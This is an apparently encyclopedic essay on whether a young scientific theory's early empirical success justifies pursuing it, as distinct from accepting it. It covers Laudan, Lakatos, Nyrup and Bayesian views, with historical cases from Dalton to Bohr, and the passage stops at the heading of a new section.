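# Early empirical success as a reason to pursue a scientific theory, and how much evidence pursuit requires

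## What it means to pursue a theory and what it means to accept it

Scientists have to decide which theories to work on before anyone knows whether those theories are right. A chemist in 1810 could spend years measuring atomic weights or could ignore John Dalton's atomic theory. A geologist in the 1920s could take up Alfred Wegener's proposal that the continents move, or ignore it. Philosophers of science call this a decision about pursuit, and they call a theory pursuit-worthy if it merits the effort. A decision about acceptance, by contrast, is about whether to treat a theory as true or as the best account available. One question is whether a young theory's first correct prediction or explanation is a good reason to keep working on it, and how much success of that kind is needed to justify the work.

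### The problem of innovation

The puzzle behind the field is the problem of innovation, which Rachel Laudan and Larry Laudan (1989) put in its usual form in *Dominance and the disunity of method*. If the standards for accepting a theory are demanding, an established theory will nearly always beat a new rival, which has been tested less and worked out in less detail. The Laudans asked "how can it ever be rational for scientists to utilize *new* theories" in that case. Yet if nobody works on a new theory, nobody will do the testing and refinement that might make it acceptable.

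Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, sees the problem as a threat to the kind of rationality that serves the growth of knowledge. An answer therefore has to show that working on the weaker theory makes sense for someone who wants to find things out. An ambitious scientist might back the weaker theory because its success would make their career, but this doesn't solve the problem. What helps a career can be bad for science, as when researchers rush to publish results without checking that others can reproduce them.

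The Laudans answered that scientists in the same field use different standards. Some can therefore favour a new theory while their colleagues still reject it, and consensus comes later, when one theory does best by all the standards in use. They illustrated this with the recent history of geophysics. Most of the literature on pursuit starts instead from an idea Larry Laudan had put forward twelve years earlier, that choosing to work on a theory and choosing to accept it are separate decisions, and reasons for one need not be reasons for the other.

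That idea came late because an older division of scientific work did not include it. In the 1930s the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach divided that work into a context of discovery and a context of justification. Nyrup (2017), in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, traces the division to debates at a conference in Prague in 1934. In a note published the following year, Reichenbach likened finding a theory to guessing riddles, and held that only the public defence of a theory follows rules that a philosopher can reconstruct. By 1938 he was assigning discovery to psychology and justification to philosophy.

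The decision to work on a theory fits neither half well. Someone has already thought of the theory, but the tests that would justify accepting it have not been done. Nyrup shows that Reichenbach dealt with such cases in two incompatible ways. He called Einstein's theory of gravitation a great discovery even before astronomers confirmed it, because the known facts already pointed towards it. But when he discussed the analogies that led Erwin Schrödinger to his version of quantum mechanics, he praised them as a guide to discovery and set them aside as irrelevant to a logical analysis. On this scheme, a reason for working on a theory was either a small piece of evidence for its truth or of no interest to philosophy.

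Larry Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) distinguishes a context of pursuit from the context of acceptance. In the context of acceptance, he wrote, scientists select the theory they will treat "as if it were true". In the context of pursuit, they decide which theories to explore, and these are often "patently less acceptable, less worthy of belief, than their rivals". Laudan wanted to block an argument, which he associated with Thomas Kuhn, Imre Lakatos and Paul Feyerabend, that science is irrational because scientists take up poorly supported theories, or several incompatible ones at the same time. Neither habit looks irrational if scientists can take up a theory without accepting it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* summarizes Laudan's rules for the two contexts, scientists should accept the research tradition that has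 solved the most problems and pursue the one that is currently solving them fastest.

Other philosophers besides Laudan drew this distinction or a similar one. Nyrup quotes an unpublished 1973 paper in which the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum credits Laudan and Philip Quinn with independently pointing it out. In 1976 Ernan McMullin separated the epistemic appraisal of a theory, which asks whether it is likely to describe the world correctly, from its heuristic appraisal, which asks what further research could do with it. Lakatos had already distinguished three senses of "acceptable" in 1968, two of which amounted only to a licence for further testing.

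### Working on a theory and relying on it

*Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer 2025) starts from Peter Achinstein's 1990 list of what pursuing a hypothesis involves. The list includes stating the hypothesis exactly, working out what follows from it, testing those consequences, extending it to further subjects and connecting it with other hypotheses. Achinstein excluded believing the hypothesis, believing it probable, and even believing it more probable than it was before one considered its competitors.

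Scientists can pursue a theory by working on the theory itself or by using it to develop other theories. Fischer contrasts the physicists who built up early quantum mechanics with those who later applied it to develop theories in chemistry. Both groups were pursuing quantum mechanics, but only the first was trying to establish it.

Accepting a theory involves stronger commitments than pursuing it. According to *Theory Pursuit* (Whitt 1990), someone who accepts a theory believes that it is the best available explanation, and that it is empirically adequate (it gets the observable facts right) or solves problems in some domain more effectively than anything else. A scientific realist who accepts it also believes that it is at least approximately true and that the entities it posits exist. Philosophers disagree about how much of this is essential, and Nyrup points out that scientists themselves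 adopt many attitudes between full belief and bare tolerance. All the versions of acceptance involve a willingness to use the theory as a premise in further reasoning, with some commitment to its fitting the world.

The standard example of pursuing a theory without accepting it comes from the history of chemistry. According to Whitt, many chemists worked on Dalton's atomic theory for most of the nineteenth century but declined to accept it. Edward Frankland said he could not "accept it as true" but would go on using it "as a useful ladder". Jacob Berzelius worked extensively on atomic weights while also publishing the theory's difficulties, saying he wanted nothing relevant to escape attention. He was trying to find out whether chemists should accept the theory. Scientists also turned theories down for lack of promise. In the 1880s, J. H. van 't Hoff judged the kinetic-molecular theory by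 its results and compared it to an investment that barely paid the going interest rate of 4 per cent.

A result can also be acceptable but leave little to pursue. David Hilbert's work on the theory of invariants, an example that Fischer takes from Thomas Nickles, solved a long-standing problem in mathematics and more or less closed the subject. Watson and Crick's structure of DNA was also acceptable and solved an old problem, but it left much to do because it suggested a copying mechanism for genetic material and opened a new field. McMullin thought that what makes a theory worth pursuing could even count against accepting it, since a theory rich in possibilities usually makes many claims that nobody has tested.

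Laudan observed that a scientist can pursue two research traditions that contradict each other, alternating between them, whereas accepting both would mean accepting a contradiction.

None of this settles what the reasons for pursuit are. As Nyrup notes, someone can grant that accepting a hypothesis differs from trying to find out whether to accept it, and still maintain that the same kinds of reason govern both. Much of the later dispute is about whether they do.

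### Kuhn's "theory choice"

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher whose *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) set off much of this debate, used "theory choice" for both pursuing a theory and accepting it. He wrote that a scientist who embraces a new paradigm early must often do so "in defiance of the evidence provided by problem-solving", trusting that it will cope with large problems it has not yet solved. This is fairly ordinary advice if it is about pursuit, but it sounds like a defence of believing against the evidence if it is about acceptance. Kuhn wrote that the issue is which paradigm should guide future research, which favours reading the remark as being about pursuit.

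Kuhn's later writing did not clear the matter up. In a 1977 essay, he argued that science needs standards on which reasonable people can disagree. If the "standards of acceptance" were too low, scientists would drop each established theory before it could answer its challenger, and if they were too high, nobody would try out anything new. This argument is about which theories different scientists try out, yet Kuhn stated it in terms of acceptance. Nyrup notes that in the same essay Kuhn allows each scientist to assign probabilities to rival theories on evidence that includes their fruitfulness and simplicity. That turns a hope about what a theory may become into an estimate of how likely it is to be true now, which is a good part of why Kuhn's critics read him as an irrationalist.

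In *Kuhn and the Question of Pursuit Worthiness*, Šešelja and Straßer distinguish three convictions that Kuhn's phrase covers. A scientist may be convinced that a theory is true or the best in its domain, that it is the best one for her to investigate, or only that it is worth someone's while to investigate. They argue that Kuhn did not distinguish the first conviction from the second and neglected the third.

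The confusion affects how historians describe disputes. The dispute between Ptolemy's astronomy and Copernicus's is a standard example of theory choice, although there was no finished heliocentric theory to choose in the sixteenth century. On Eli Lichtenstein's account, which Fischer follows, Copernicus predicted that further revision probably wouldn't make the Ptolemaic systems both simpler and more accurate, and that a deeper change of concepts might do better. His contemporaries could dispute those predictions without yet having to decide how the heavens were arranged.

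### Worth pursuing for whom, and compared with what

Calling a theory worth pursuing leaves open who should pursue it and for what goals. In *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer propose a general form for such claims: a person or group is rational in working on something exactly when that work serves a specified set of goals. Two people who seem to disagree about a theory may therefore have different pursuers or goals in mind.

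A claim that a theory is worth pursuing concerns epistemic pursuit-worthiness if the goals are purely epistemic, such as explanation or accurate description. Practical pursuit-worthiness adds ethical, social or economic goals. Research that depends on vivisection might be worth pursuing epistemically but not practically for anyone who objects to the method. Fischer concedes that the boundary is not sharp. Basic research on cells may answer a purely theoretical question, but people fund it largely because they want to cure cancer.

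Y can be a single scientist or a whole community, and the answer often differs between the two. Historians can ask whether Wegener and each of his followers had good reason to work on continental drift, given their particular interests and preferences. They can also ask whether drift was an attractive theory for the earth sciences of the time, whoever took it up. Šešelja and colleagues call the first kind of claim a research directive, because it is about what someone should do, and the second an evaluative stance. A philosopher can think climate research is extremely worthwhile without being obliged to do any. So members of a community can pursue different theories without disagreeing, as long as they agree on which theories deserve attention and divide up the work.

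Judgements may also be absolute or comparative. An absolute judgement is about whether a theory meets a threshold at which the expected gain justifies the effort. A comparative judgement is about whether pursuing the theory is better than other uses of the same effort. Comparison is simple when two projects need the same resources and one has the larger expected gain, or when they promise the same gain and one needs fewer resources. Duerr and Fischer observe that usually both differ. Šešelja and colleagues add an example in which the theory that looks best by itself would use up the whole budget. A funder might then do better to support two cheaper theories, even if one of them is less promising than the expensive one, so a theory can meet the absolute threshold and still get no support.

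Judgements made before the research, which Fischer calls ex-ante, weigh what it can be expected to yield, while post-hoc judgements weigh what it did yield. The two are easy to confuse. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria cause peptic ulcers when most research favoured excess acid as the cause. Whether their hypothesis deserved work depends on the evidence and the open possibilities at the time, not on its having turned out to be right. Likewise, a theory that eventually failed may have been well worth pursuing.

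### Preliminary empirical success

A theory has preliminary empirical success when it has produced its first correct predictions or explanations, but these are too few or too weakly tested to justify accepting it. Niels Bohr's model of the atom had this kind of success in 1913. Bohr assumed that electrons can move only in certain stable orbits and that an atom gives off radiation only when an electron jumps between them, which contradicted accepted electrodynamics. From these assumptions he derived an expression for the wavelengths of light emitted by hydrogen that had the same form as the Balmer formula, which was already known from experiment. Nyrup, drawing on Achinstein's study of the episode, stresses that Bohr did not call the model correct or even probable on this basis. He wrote to one colleague that his results gave him hope of learning how electrons are arranged in atoms, and to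 another that he had stopped speculating until there were experimental results. In his papers he argued for testing and developing the model, partly on the basis of the hydrogen result.

Duerr and Fischer think that a success like Bohr's can be a reason to pursue a theory. Researchers want theories that succeed empirically, and an early success may indicate that more will follow. This, they suggest, is plausibly why scientists put so much weight on novel predictions, meaning successful predictions of something the theory was not built to fit. Their argument requires some reason to expect past success to continue, but the theory need not be probably true. A false theory can produce good results for a long time, and that may be enough for someone deciding what to work on next year.

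Whether early success is a reason to pursue a theory does not settle how much success pursuit requires. Someone might hold that early success always counts in a theory's favour and still think that a theory with none can deserve work, because it is cheap to test or would explain a great deal if true. Another view is that a theory needs at least one success before it deserves work, and that even several are too few when the next experiment costs billions. The amount required also depends on who is deciding. A doctoral student with three years to do research and an agency dividing a national budget can agree entirely about what the same two or three confirmed predictions show and reasonably make different decisions about pursuing the theory.

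## The case that early success is a reason to continue

Bohr's hydrogen result encouraged him to continue with his model, but showing that such a result is a good reason to continue requires an argument. Imre Lakatos appealed to correct predictions of new facts, and Larry Laudan to how fast a line of research solves problems. Other philosophers have considered how much a theory would explain.

### Correct predictions and problems solved per year

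Lakatos judged whole research programmes, meaning series of theories that share a core of assumptions. As Douglas and Magnus (2013) summarize his test in *State of the field*, a programme is progressive if it leads to theories that make novel predictions and many of those predictions are correct, and degenerating otherwise. Lakatos thought nothing else counted for or against a programme, whereas Douglas and Magnus claim only that such progress counts in its favour.

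Early participants in this debate counted a prediction as novel only if a scientist made it before anyone had the evidence. That definition leaves out some impressive cases. When Augustin Fresnel developed his wave theory of light in the early nineteenth century, physicists already knew that light passing a straight edge produces a pattern of fringes, but he did not need the fringe measurements to construct his theory. Once he had the wavelength of his light, he could calculate the fringes for any arrangement of obstacles. Most philosophers now count such results as novel because the theorist did not build the theory to fit them. It is often hard to establish whether a theorist relied on a known fact. Bohr's formula for hydrogen, for example, was novel only if he did not rely on the Balmer formula when he built his model.

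Laudan's test covers more than predictions. Moser (1991), in *Scientific Rationality and Progress*, explains that it considers both empirical problems, such as why heavy bodies fall in a regular way, and conceptual problems, such as a contradiction inside a theory or a clash with another theory that scientists have good reason to believe. An anomaly, in Laudan's usage, is an empirical problem that a theory has failed to solve and a rival has solved. A theory's problem-solving effectiveness is the total of the empirical problems it solves minus the total of its anomalies and conceptual problems, with each problem weighted by importance. A theory can solve a problem without being true or even well confirmed, as long as it entails at least an approximate statement of the fact in question.

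The rate of progress is the change in this effectiveness over a given period. Laudan held that it is "always rational to pursue" a research tradition with a higher rate of progress than its rivals. The invented example in the table shows how this rule can favour a theory that is far behind. Every problem in the table has the same weight, and "difficulties" includes both anomalies and conceptual problems.

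| | Problems solved | Difficulties | Effectiveness now | Effectiveness five years ago | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old theory | 200 | 20 | 180 | 175 | 1 |
| New theory | 30 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 4 |

By Laudan's standards, scientists should accept the old theory, because its effectiveness is 180 and the new theory's is 20. They may still rationally pursue the new theory, because its effectiveness is growing four times as fast. If both rates stayed the same, the gap of 160 would shrink by three a year, and the new theory would take about 53 years to catch up. Scientists can therefore meet Laudan's standard for pursuing the new theory without expecting it to overtake the old one soon.

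### Atoms against affinities

Laudan's historical example is Dalton's atomic theory. In Dalton's day, most chemists explained reactions by elective affinities, each element's tendency to combine with some elements rather than others. As Fischer recounts, the affinity theory had gathered support for a century and could explain many reactions. Dalton's theory faced serious problems, but it implied that elements combine in definite proportions by weight, and in simple multiples of those proportions. For instance, a given weight of carbon takes up twice as much oxygen in carbon dioxide as in carbon monoxide. Chemists could work out the relative weights of atoms from such proportions, and an active programme of measurement followed.

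Whitt counts William Hyde Wollaston, along with Berzelius and Frankland, among the chemists who used the theory without accepting it. In 1814, Wollaston published on "chemical equivalents", a term that refers to the weights in which substances combine and leaves open whether those substances consist of atoms.

The episode fits Laudan's rule but does not show that the theory's rate of progress motivated the chemists. From the start, chemists could also use Dalton's theory to decide what to measure next, before it had solved enough problems to have a rate of progress. A chemist who took it up in 1810 might have been responding to its first results or to the work it made possible. These motives are difficult to separate because the first results were measurements that led to more measurements.

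### Growth that is not patchwork

Moser points out a weakness in Laudan's count. Suppose a theory fails to fit an observation, and its supporters add an ad hoc assumption, one whose only purpose is to make the theory fit. The theory now solves one more problem and has one fewer anomaly, so its effectiveness has gone up. By repeating this, its supporters could give it an excellent rate of progress. Moser objects that the count makes ad hoc repairs rational, although modern scientists have generally preferred simpler theories.

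*Indices of Theory Promise* (Whitt 1992) gives a more discriminating list of signs that a theory is promising. Some of these indices are historical, meaning they concern what the theory has already done. The most important for early success is empirical fertility, a theory's demonstrated capacity for empirical growth. A theory shows this capacity by solving its existing problems more accurately, solving more problems, and extending to new kinds of problem without ad hoc hypotheses. For example, more exact atomic weights for familiar compounds would improve accuracy, and weights for compounds that nobody had analysed before would add to the number of problems solved.

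The ban on ad hoc hypotheses deals with Moser's patches when scientists can recognize them, but often they can't do so immediately. When chemists discovered argon, it had no place in Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table, and someone suggested adding a column, which might have been a patch to save the table. But Douglas and Magnus report that chemists soon successfully predicted neon and other noble gases, and the new column came to look like a legitimate extension. Without those predictions, they suggest, it would have looked ad hoc. So scientists may have to wait for further successes to find out whether an earlier one was genuine.

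Whitt's other historical index, conceptual viability, concerns the growth of a theory's ideas. Whitt (1988), in *Conceptual dimensions of theory appraisal*, describes how scientists can develop these ideas by refining the theory's concepts, borrowing resources from theories in other fields, or achieving greater consilience, which means accounting for a wider variety of independent phenomena. Conceptual viability can improve in years when the number of solved problems hardly changes, so a tally like the one in the table would miss most of this growth.

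### Why one correct prediction may lead to others

None of this explains why a theory that has done well should go on doing well. For novel predictions, Douglas and Magnus offer part of an explanation, which starts from the problem of fitting curves to data. Given ten measurements, a mathematician can almost always find a polynomial with ten adjustable coefficients that passes exactly through all of them. It will usually be a poor guide to the eleventh, because it fits the errors in the data as well as the underlying pattern. Statisticians call this overfitting. One safeguard, the Akaike Information Criterion, penalizes each extra parameter. Its usual form is

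AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data. A lower score is better, so an extra parameter is worth adding only if it raises ln L by more than 1.

Scientists can tailor a theory to known facts in much the same way, but no formula of this kind protects them, because Newtonian mechanics as a whole, unlike a Newtonian description of a particular system, has no definite number of parameters. A successful novel prediction gives some protection, because the theorist could not have adjusted the theory to fit a result they did not use. This success is some reason to think the theory has caught a real pattern and will fit further cases. It also shows that the theory can lead scientists to facts they had not connected with it before. Douglas and Magnus call this a "modest inductive assurance",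 since the next prediction may still fail. They also think novel success may be the main sign, early in a theory's life, that it is worth pursuing. This supplies part of what Duerr and Fischer's argument needed, a reason to expect past success to continue.

Some predictions succeed by luck. Bode's Law, a formula for the planets' distances from the sun, fitted the planets known when astronomers proposed it and then correctly predicted the distance of Uranus and the location of the asteroid belt. But in 1846 astronomers discovered Neptune far from where the formula predicted. Douglas and Magnus point out that Bode's Law had no underlying mechanism, so its two successes supported no explanation that astronomers could use elsewhere. Fresnel derived his fringes from an account of how light waves interfere, and the same account also implied an unexpected bright spot, which observation confirmed.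 A successful prediction is therefore a better sign of promise if it follows from the explanatory part of a theory. Even then, it gives the most assurance against overfitting for cases like those already tested. Fresnel's success with one obstacle was an excellent reason to try another, but a much weaker reason to expect his theory to explain how light is emitted.

Some philosophers doubt that prediction has any special value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, John Maynard Keynes thought its value was only apparent. A scientist who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for proposing it, while one who builds a hypothesis to fit the data may have none. The hypothesis that predicts successfully is then better supported because of that earlier reason, not because of the prediction. More recently, David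 Harker and Robin Collins have argued that prediction is only a stand-in for explanatory or unifying power.

These objections weaken claims about confirmation more than claims about pursuit. If successful predictions tend to come from theories that have good hidden support or unify a field, they are still useful to someone who can't yet inspect those qualities directly. Douglas and Magnus argue that scientists are usually in this position, because their theories are incomplete and they disagree about what counts as a good explanation. Quantum mechanics made correct predictions from the beginning, but physicists came to see it as explanatory partly because their standards of explanation later changed. Waiting for agreement on its explanatory power would have delayed work on the theory for a long time.

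### Explanation as a reason for pursuit

A theory's first success may also be an explanation of something puzzling. Many philosophers think scientists can infer that a hypothesis is true from how good an explanation it gives, which they call inference to the best explanation. The main difficulty, which Peter Lipton named Voltaire's Objection, is that a hypothesis might explain a great deal if it were true, but this doesn't seem to make it more likely to be true, and believing it for that reason looks like wishful thinking.

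In *How Explanatory Reasoning Justifies Pursuit*, Nyrup avoids the objection by arguing that explanatory power justifies investigating a hypothesis before it justifies believing it. He follows Charles Peirce, the American philosopher who introduced this type of reasoning. Scientists want to understand things as well as collect truths, so learning that a highly explanatory hypothesis is true is more valuable than learning that a less explanatory one is. Other things being equal, the more explanatory hypothesis is therefore the better one to investigate. Nyrup compares the choice to that of treasure hunters who can search only one of two caves. Both caves are equally likely to hold treasure, but one could hold twice as much. The hunters should search that one, although the larger possible haul does not make treasure any more likely to be there.

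Nyrup puts the argument in terms of expected value. One way for an investigation to pay off is that the hypothesis is true and the investigation leads scientists to accept it. The contribution of this outcome is

value of correctly accepting the hypothesis × probability of accepting it, if it is true and scientists pursue it × probability that it is true.

Suppose that two hypotheses each have a 10 per cent chance of being true, and that if either is true, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of leading scientists to accept it. Suppose also that correctly accepting the more explanatory hypothesis has a value of 50, and correctly accepting the other has a value of 20. The chance of correct acceptance then adds 50 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 4 to the expected value of pursuing the more explanatory hypothesis, and 20 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 1.6 to that of pursuing the other. The more explanatory hypothesis is the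 better one to pursue, even though scientists have no more reason to believe it.

A case from particle physics shows how explanatory power can lead scientists to pursue a hypothesis. In the 1950s physicists were puzzled by a set of particle decays. The masses suggested that a single particle was decaying in different ways, but this was incompatible with parity conservation, the principle that physical processes do not distinguish left from right. In 1956 T. D. Lee and C. N. Yang proposed that the weak interaction, the force behind these decays, might violate the principle. Nyrup, who takes the case from the historian and philosopher Allan Franklin, notes that others had already mentioned this as a logical possibility but had aroused little interest. Lee and Yang offered it as a solution to the puzzle and suggested experiments, and physicists took it up, though many expected it to fail. Richard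 Feynman bet Norman Ramsey 50 dollars to 1 that the experiments would not show a violation of parity, and lost when they did.

Explanatory power, in Nyrup's sense, is what a hypothesis would explain if it were true. A hypothesis can have it before anything has been confirmed, so it is a different kind of reason from a record of correct predictions. A first detailed explanation still matters on this view, because it shows that the theory can explain what its supporters hoped it would. Before Bohr did the calculation, someone could have doubted that a model of electron orbits would ever yield the hydrogen wavelengths. Nyrup's argument also holds only if everything else is equal. Revising a hypothesis to explain more may make it less plausible, which can cancel the benefit.

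### Tracing coincidences to a common origin

Scientists seem to have been especially attracted to one kind of explanation, which the historian of science Michel Janssen called the common-origin inference in 2002. For example, someone who sees the lights go out all over a city at once will infer a power failure, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if everyone had switched off their lights at the same moment. *Cosmic Conundrums, Common Origins, and Omnivorous Constraints* (Duerr and Wolf, 2025) lists Janssen's scientific examples, including Einstein's special theory of relativity and Darwin's theory of evolution, which traced a wide range of facts about living things to descent from a common ancestor.

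Einstein's case is useful because his main rival, Hendrik Lorentz, agreed with him about the measurements. *Common Origin Inferences and the Material Theory of Induction* (Norton, 2025) compares the two. Both expected moving bodies to contract and moving processes to slow down, by the same amounts, whatever the bodies were made of. Lorentz believed that light travels through a medium, the ether, and that only observers at rest in it measured true lengths and times. Measurements by moving observers needed correcting. On this view, it was a strange coincidence that every kind of matter behaved in exactly the way that made the ether undetectable. Einstein traced the agreement to a single origin. He held that all these measurements show space and time as they really are, and that space and time have the structure special relativity describes. Lorentz's account also required a state of rest that,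 on his own view, no experiment could ever identify.

Janssen thought that inferences like this can be strong evidence for a theory's truth, and he resisted limiting them to decisions about what to work on. Duerr and Wolf do limit them this way. They object that Janssen relies on a few historical cases and doesn't show how often scientists have proposed an attractive common origin and been wrong. Norton describes some cases where they were wrong. Eighteenth-century chemists explained the shared properties of metals by supposing that all metals contain a substance called phlogiston. They wrongly assumed that compounds take their properties from their ingredients. Sodium explodes in water and chlorine is a noxious gas, but together they make table salt. Isaac Newton thought that the light of a kitchen fire and the light of the sun should have the same cause, although one comes from combustion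 and the other from nuclear fusion.

These failures are a strong reason not to believe a theory just because it traces many facts to one origin, but a weaker reason not to work on it, since scientists find out whether the origin is real by working on the theory. Norton reports that Janssen himself now thinks of these inferences more as incentives to further research. On Norton's account, a scientist who adopts such a hypothesis takes on an obligation to find independent evidence for it. In 1543, Copernicus published his explanation that Mars, Jupiter and Saturn seem to move backwards just when they are opposite the sun because the Earth is overtaking them. Galileo later found some independent support with his telescope, but Robert Hooke was still calling heliocentrism a hypothesis in 1674. The steady-state cosmologists of the mid-twentieth century took on a similar obligation. They assumed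 that the universe looks broadly the same at all times as well as in all places, and concluded that new matter must constantly appear as the universe expands. Over several decades they failed to find independent support for the assumption, and cosmologists abandoned the theory.

### What a track record can't settle

A new theory has no track record. In the invented example, the new theory's effectiveness was zero five years ago, so Laudan's rule gave nobody a reason to work on it then. Fischer concludes that the rule does not solve the problem of innovation, because a theory can have a high rate of progress only if some scientists have already decided that it deserves their time. Novel predictions raise the same problem, since somebody has to derive and test them. This objection seems correct, and it shows that early success is a reason to continue with a theory or to join work on it. The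 first people to take it up need other reasons. They might appeal to what the theory would explain, as Nyrup does, or to Whitt's formal indices, which concern the guidance a theory gives for future research.

Scientists may also disagree about what the record is. Laudan held that a problem counts for more if it is more general, for example, and that an anomaly becomes more serious the longer a theory has failed to solve it. Fischer doubts that this settles actual disputes, since people who disagree about whether a programme deserves pursuit will probably also disagree about how much its problems matter. In *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, von Eckardt (1990) criticizes Laudan's rule with particular attention to cognitive science, whose claim to be worth pursuing was then in dispute. Such a dispute is a demanding test for the rule, because critics who think a field's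 researchers are asking the wrong questions will not be persuaded by how many of those questions have been answered.

Moser argues that Laudan's theory of rationality is circular. Laudan defines rationality in terms of progress, and progress in terms of adequate solutions to problems, but he also says that scientists need standards of rational adequacy to decide which solutions are adequate. If Moser is right, the rate of progress can't be the foundation of scientific rationality. It could still be a useful sign of promise for scientists who already agree on what a good solution looks like. Chemists comparing measurements of combining weights, for example, could largely agree on this.

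Even when people agree on a theory's record, that record may be a poor guide to its future progress. A trend may last because, as Fischer argues, a field that is developing quickly tends to produce new questions quickly, so a newcomer can hope to find some that are easy to answer. But progress may also slow, because people who solve the easy problems first will find the remaining ones harder. Suppose the new theory in the table gained 8, 6, 3, 2 and 1 in its five years. Its average is still 4 a year, but in the latest year it gained no more than the old theory did. Whether it leads therefore depends on the period over which we measure the rate, which Laudan does not specify. A slow period is not conclusive either, and Lakatos conceded to Feyerabend that a degenerating programme may recover.

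How successful particle physics looks depends on the period measured. Physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012, but more than a decade of searching since then has not conclusively revealed any further new particles. Fischer observes that this is a low rate of progress, which anyone who wants a new collider costing billions has to explain. The programme looks highly successful, however, when measured over the twentieth century and the early twenty-first. Neither measurement shows what a new collider would find at unexplored energies. The poor recent record is a reason to ask for a better argument for the collider, but Fischer does not think it is enough to reject the proposal.

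The rate also depends on how many people are doing the work. Suppose 40 researchers produced the new theory's gain of 4 a year and 5 researchers produced the old theory's gain of 1. The new theory then gained 0.1 per researcher each year and the old one 0.2, which reverses the ranking. Duerr and Fischer's historical example is general relativity. Physicists worked on it intensively and with good results for about a decade after 1915. It stagnated outside the mainstream of physics between about 1925 and 1955, then revived in the mid-to-late 1950s, with more researchers and more results. If a high rate of progress were necessary for pursuit, general relativity would not have been worth working on in 1940.

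General relativity in 1940 is a counterexample only to a stronger rule than Laudan's. He held that it is always rational to pursue the tradition with the highest rate of progress, which does not imply that it is irrational to pursue any other. The dates also do not show why progress was slow. Physicists may have produced little because few of them worked on the theory, or few may have worked on it because the problems they could then tackle had become too hard or too remote from observation, or both. The case does show that a low rate of progress is weak evidence against a theory when hardly anybody is working on it.

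Dividing the number of problems solved each year by the number of researchers removes one distortion, but the result can still mislead. If only a handful of people work on a theory, they may have chosen its easiest problems, in which case a hundred newcomers would not do as well. Popularity can also sustain itself, because more researchers will solve more of a theory's problems each year, and by Laudan's rule this is a reason for still more researchers to join.

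Defenders of early success can accept most of these objections if they treat a track record as one fallible indicator among several. McMullin distinguished a theory's proven fertility (its record) from its untested fertility (its potential for new research), and he thought only the record was relevant to acceptance. Fischer finds this division too sharp because a good record is plausibly some guide to potential. Whitt's list also includes the record as one consideration among others. Finding out how reliable a guide the record is in practice partly requires studies that compare early judgements of research with later results.

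A record is also a better guide when the next task closely resembles the earlier ones. A chemist in 1815 who had seen several compounds fit Dalton's proportions had good reason to analyse another, because the method was the same. A physicist who proposes to search at energies that no machine has reached can learn much less from either the successes of the last century or the lack of new particles since 2012.

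## The view that pursuit needs the same kind of support, only less of it

A correct prediction usually makes a theory more probable, and many philosophers have thought that this is why it gives scientists a reason to keep working on the theory. On their view, pursuing a theory requires the same kind of support as accepting it, but less of it. A theory with a 10 per cent chance of being true might be too improbable to accept but still worth a few years of work.

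Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how early success would count on this view. For a theory H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E),

where P(H) is the probability of the theory before the evidence comes in and P(H|E) is its probability afterwards. P(E|H) is how probable the evidence is if the theory is true, and P(E) is how probable it is overall. Suppose a new theory starts at 1 per cent and implies a result that would have only a 10 per cent chance of occurring if the theory were false. P(E) is then 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.109. If the result occurs, the probability of the theory rises to 0.01/0.109, or about 9 per cent. The theory is still probably false, but it is nine times as probable as before, which may be enough to justify more work.

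### Plausibility before testing

This view developed out of a dispute about whether philosophers could say anything useful about how scientists arrive at hypotheses. In 1958 Norwood Russell Hanson argued that reasons for suggesting a hypothesis differ in type from reasons for accepting it. He thought that reasons for suggesting one, such as analogy, symmetry, simplicity and elegance, could make it a plausible conjecture but could never establish it. Nyrup points out that Hanson's distinction was less sharp than this suggests, since Hanson also held that such considerations still count in favour of a hypothesis after scientists have tested it, and that experience shows them to be fairly reliable.

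Wesley Salmon replied in 1967 by distinguishing between thinking of a hypothesis, judging whether it is plausible, and testing it. He left the first to psychologists. He argued that plausibility is just prior probability, the P(H) in Bayes' theorem. A good analogy raises this probability, which scientists use to decide whether a hypothesis deserves a test. Carl Kordig made a similar division in 1978 and held that the same good reasons support a hypothesis's plausibility before a test and its acceptability afterwards, although he did not equate either with a probability. In 1982 Robert McLaughlin extended the idea to invention, arguing that when a scientist constructs a hypothesis by analogy with something familiar, the analogy also supports the hypothesis's plausibility.

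The plausibility view explains why scientists ignore most of the ideas that reach them. The physicist Steven Weinberg wrote in 1992 that he received about fifty preprints a week, along with letters proposing all sorts of would-be science, and had to judge most of these ideas not worth pursuing. If he had to choose quickly, dismissing the least probable ones was a sensible start. But Weinberg also thought his own theories were worth taking seriously even though he described them as tentative and incomplete, so he can hardly have meant that they were probably true as they stood.

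Nyrup objects that defenders of this view assumed, without much argument, that any good reason for working on a hypothesis must also be a weak reason for accepting it. Larry Laudan and Martin Curd both challenged this assumption in 1980. Some cases also fit the view poorly, such as that of the physicists who kept testing for a "fifth force" after experiments had ruled it out.

Pursuit might still require a minimum of plausibility, since it seems pointless to investigate a hypothesis that has no chance of being true. Nyrup accepts this only with qualifications. Scientists may work on a theory they know to be false because they hope to turn it into one that could be true, or to find out what it gets right. In that case, it must be plausible that the theory can be improved or that it contains some truth. Nyrup adds that it is equally pointless to test a hypothesis that has no chance of being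 false. This is a problem for the idea that pursuit and acceptance lie on a single scale, because a higher probability always strengthens the case for accepting a theory but beyond some point weakens the case for testing it.

According to Duerr and Fischer, even Laudan seems to hint, in a passage of his 1996 book *Beyond Positivism and Relativism*, that the criteria for pursuit are watered-down criteria for acceptance. If that is what he meant, it fits badly with the next page, where he sharply distinguishes the rules for pursuit from those for acceptance. It also fits badly with his rule about the rate of progress, which a new theory satisfies by improving faster than its rivals, not by reaching some lower total.

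### Bohr's three papers of 1913

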